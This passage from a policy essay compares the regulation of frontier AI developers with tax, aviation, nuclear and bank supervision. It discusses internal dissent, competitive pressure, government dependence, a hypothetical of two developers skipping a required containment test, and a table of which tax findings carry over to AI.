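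People inside a company can also disagree strongly about safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment methods, stayed but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If a survey asked whether Anthropic trusted its regulator, the answer would depend on who filled it in.

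Employees who accept a safety duty may lack the power to carry it out. At Boeing, some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Managers often overruled the experts who objected.

The research on trust is harder to apply to AI developers than the research on audits, because most of the evidence on trust comes from individuals, including the students in the 44-nation experiment. The Dutch survey of large organisations fitted the theory less well. Audit studies have measured what companies reported and paid, although their results conflict.

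A regulator can use differences among the people in a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who is making the decision. The objector's pay and promotion should not depend on the launch. The public would learn who made the decision, but only the outside supervisor would learn who objected.

Naming a decision-maker could lead the company to choose a scapegoat or make managers too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare overcautious managers to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge whether the person answered warnings and stated the uncertainty, not just whether the decision turned out badly. This seems right, but reviewers who already know about an accident may find it hard to judge the earlier decision fairly.

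### Rivals and other countries

A shop that pays its taxes may lose some customers to one that doesn't, but it rarely has to match its rival within weeks. Frontier developers often believe they must match their rivals that quickly, which is why several have written clauses about competitors into their safety frameworks.

Long-term contracts add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs revenue from new models, so a delay can cost much more than the testers' salaries.

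Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. When people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers, but Amodei gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion.

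In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A slower race could protect Anthropic's lead, although this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Developers can also keep a product out of a market whose rules they dislike. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Governments that want data centres, jobs and early access to new models have a reason to give in when developers threaten to do this.

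Tax authorities are familiar with this problem, because multinational companies move profits to low-tax countries and governments compete to attract them. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%, partly to limit this competition. Multinationals are therefore a better comparison for AI developers than individual taxpayers such as plumbers.

A regulator can reduce the competitive pressure by examining the same issue at several developers at once, which bank supervisors call a horizontal examination. If every developer has to show its containment tests in the same month, each has less reason to fear that it is the only one being careful. This works only for companies the regulator has authority over, so a developer in another country could still gain an advantage by being less careful.

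### When the government is also a customer

A tax office seldom needs anything from a particular taxpayer except money. Governments, by contrast, use AI models in their own work. A defence ministry that relied on a developer's model might oppose an order to withdraw it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that some governments depend on AI companies for investment and tax revenue.

Regulators also learn much of what they know about AI from the companies. Even bank supervisors with broad powers can't read everything a bank produces, so they rely on summaries the bank prepares. An official who learns how to judge a model mainly from the company that built it may accept that company's view of what matters.

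A government that depends on AI developers can still be strict with them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models, even though the government's testing unit had worked with the company for two years. A government with close ties to developers may also treat them inconsistently, harshly if they have fallen out of favour and leniently if it needs them.

Bank regulators have developed some protections against this. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes Wills, who recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and dividing the work between agencies, so that a company can't easily win over all of them. Governments could also keep the officials who buy AI separate from those who regulate it. None of this would help much if a country had only one acceptable supplier.

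### Two developers that skip the same test

Suppose the law requires AI developers to run a containment test before releasing a model, and two developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model without the required test. Alder's staff forgot to repeat the test after a late change to the model, noticed two weeks later, and told the regulator. At Birch, an executive cancelled the test to launch before a rival, and the regulator learned of it from an employee.

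Tax officials would treat Alder's breach as a mistake and Birch's as deliberate. They would help Alder correct the error and might impose a small penalty or none because it came forward. They would fine Birch and look more closely at its other releases. Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, describe a similar policy in aviation, where FAA programmes reduce or waive enforcement for those who disclose breaches. Mills warned in a Federal News Network interview, *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, that nobody would have a reason to come forward without the threat of a fine.

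The regulator can easily show that neither company ran the test. Intent is harder to prove because Birch will probably claim that it forgot too. A written record of who cancelled the test would settle the question.

The tax advice is not enough for dealing with the models themselves. A tax office could give Alder a month to correct its return, but Alder's untested model may be as dangerous as Birch's. The regulator should make both companies restrict the risky functions until they have run the test, and decide on penalties afterwards. If the test concerned only a minor risk, both models could reasonably stay in use.

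Restricting both models also reduces the advantage each gave its developer over competitors. Alder got its head start by accident, but letting it keep all of that lead would show other developers that they can benefit from forgetting a test.

The regulator supervises only a few developers, so it can ask each one whether it repeated its tests after late changes, and check the answers. It doesn't have to rely on Birch's fine to deter the others.

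What happened inside each company could change how much blame it deserves. If Alder's managers had just halved the testing team, a forgotten test was a predictable result of their decision. Some staff at Birch may have objected, and one of them told the regulator. A fine alone would not give those staff more say, so the regulator could also require that someone outside the launch team have the authority to stop a release.

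If Birch also supplies the defence ministry, officials may look for a reason to make an exception. That would be harder if a rule written in advance disabled the risky functions of any untested model until it passed the test. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after prices move by a set amount. Whether a breach was a mistake or deliberate is therefore still useful for deciding penalties, but it should not determine whether an untested model stays in use.

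### Aviation, nuclear power and banking

In some respects, other industries resemble frontier AI more closely than tax does. Aviation regulators approve a design before passengers fly in it, which makes sense when accidents can't be undone. But approval is only reliable if the design is checked properly. Brundage and colleagues report that the FAA had delegated so much of this work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. The plane crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then limited self-certification of safety-critical systems.

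When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the others and found that safety improved after the sales, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. A likely reason for the improvement is that a safety incident can shut a reactor and stop it earning money.

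The estimates behind this result are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, as LSE (2014) acknowledges. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later raised several problems in a replication, and Hausman (2019) replied to them in *Comment*. The result may also not apply to AI, since a developer can harm others and keep selling its model. Competition would be more likely to improve AI safety if a serious incident automatically took the model off the market.

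Banking provides the best evidence that supervision itself matters. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in five southern American states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche found that thrifts there raised their risky property investments by up to five percentage points of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. The increase stopped after federal regulators sent in examiners from other regions in 1986. The affected thrifts still failed more often, and at a higher cost to the public.

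The office moved for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition, and similar commercial banks with a different supervisor did not take the same extra risks. The study therefore comes closer than most to showing what happens when inspectors leave but the rules stay the same.

Stricter supervision has drawbacks too. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that during the 2008 financial crisis it sped up the closure of failing banks and reduced the public deposit insurer's losses, but also reduced lending. Stricter supervision also doesn't always work. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, discusses the spring of 2023, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred.

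Anthropic has borrowed part of the banking model by giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, September 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). But Julie Andersen Hill, a legal scholar who studies bank supervision, pointed out that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, while these evaluators can only investigate and report.

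Banking regulation is a better guide than tax for the daily supervision of a few complex companies, and aviation regulation is better for deciding when an AI model may be released. Tax research is still more useful on self-reporting and on why people comply, because it covers far more cases and researchers have tested its ideas in large experiments. A regulator could reasonably use all three.

### Which tax findings carry over

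| Tax finding | Does it carry over? | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| People cheat less on income that others report | Yes | Fewer outsiders hold the facts that matter |
| An audit that misses a breach can lead to more evasion | Yes, probably | Regulators will examine the same few companies repeatedly |
| Some companies keep their reported size below an audit threshold | Yes | The threshold may be computing power instead of assets |
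| A higher expected penalty deters evasion | With changes | The penalty has to outweigh a head start that the developer may keep |
| Officials should help with mistakes and punish deliberate breaches | With changes | A dangerous model needs the same restriction in both cases |
| Fair treatment and trust can increase willing compliance | With changes | The regulator has to reach the people who hold the information and make the decisions |
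| Cooperative supervision gives companies more certainty | With changes | It needs compulsory supervision for companies that leave |
| Auditing a small random sample is enough | No | A regulator can examine every developer and choose at random which tests to repeat |
| The authority can collect what it is owed later | Not for severe harm | Checks have to come before the dangerous step |
| A small rate of evasion is tolerable | Not for severe harm | One failure could outweigh many successes |
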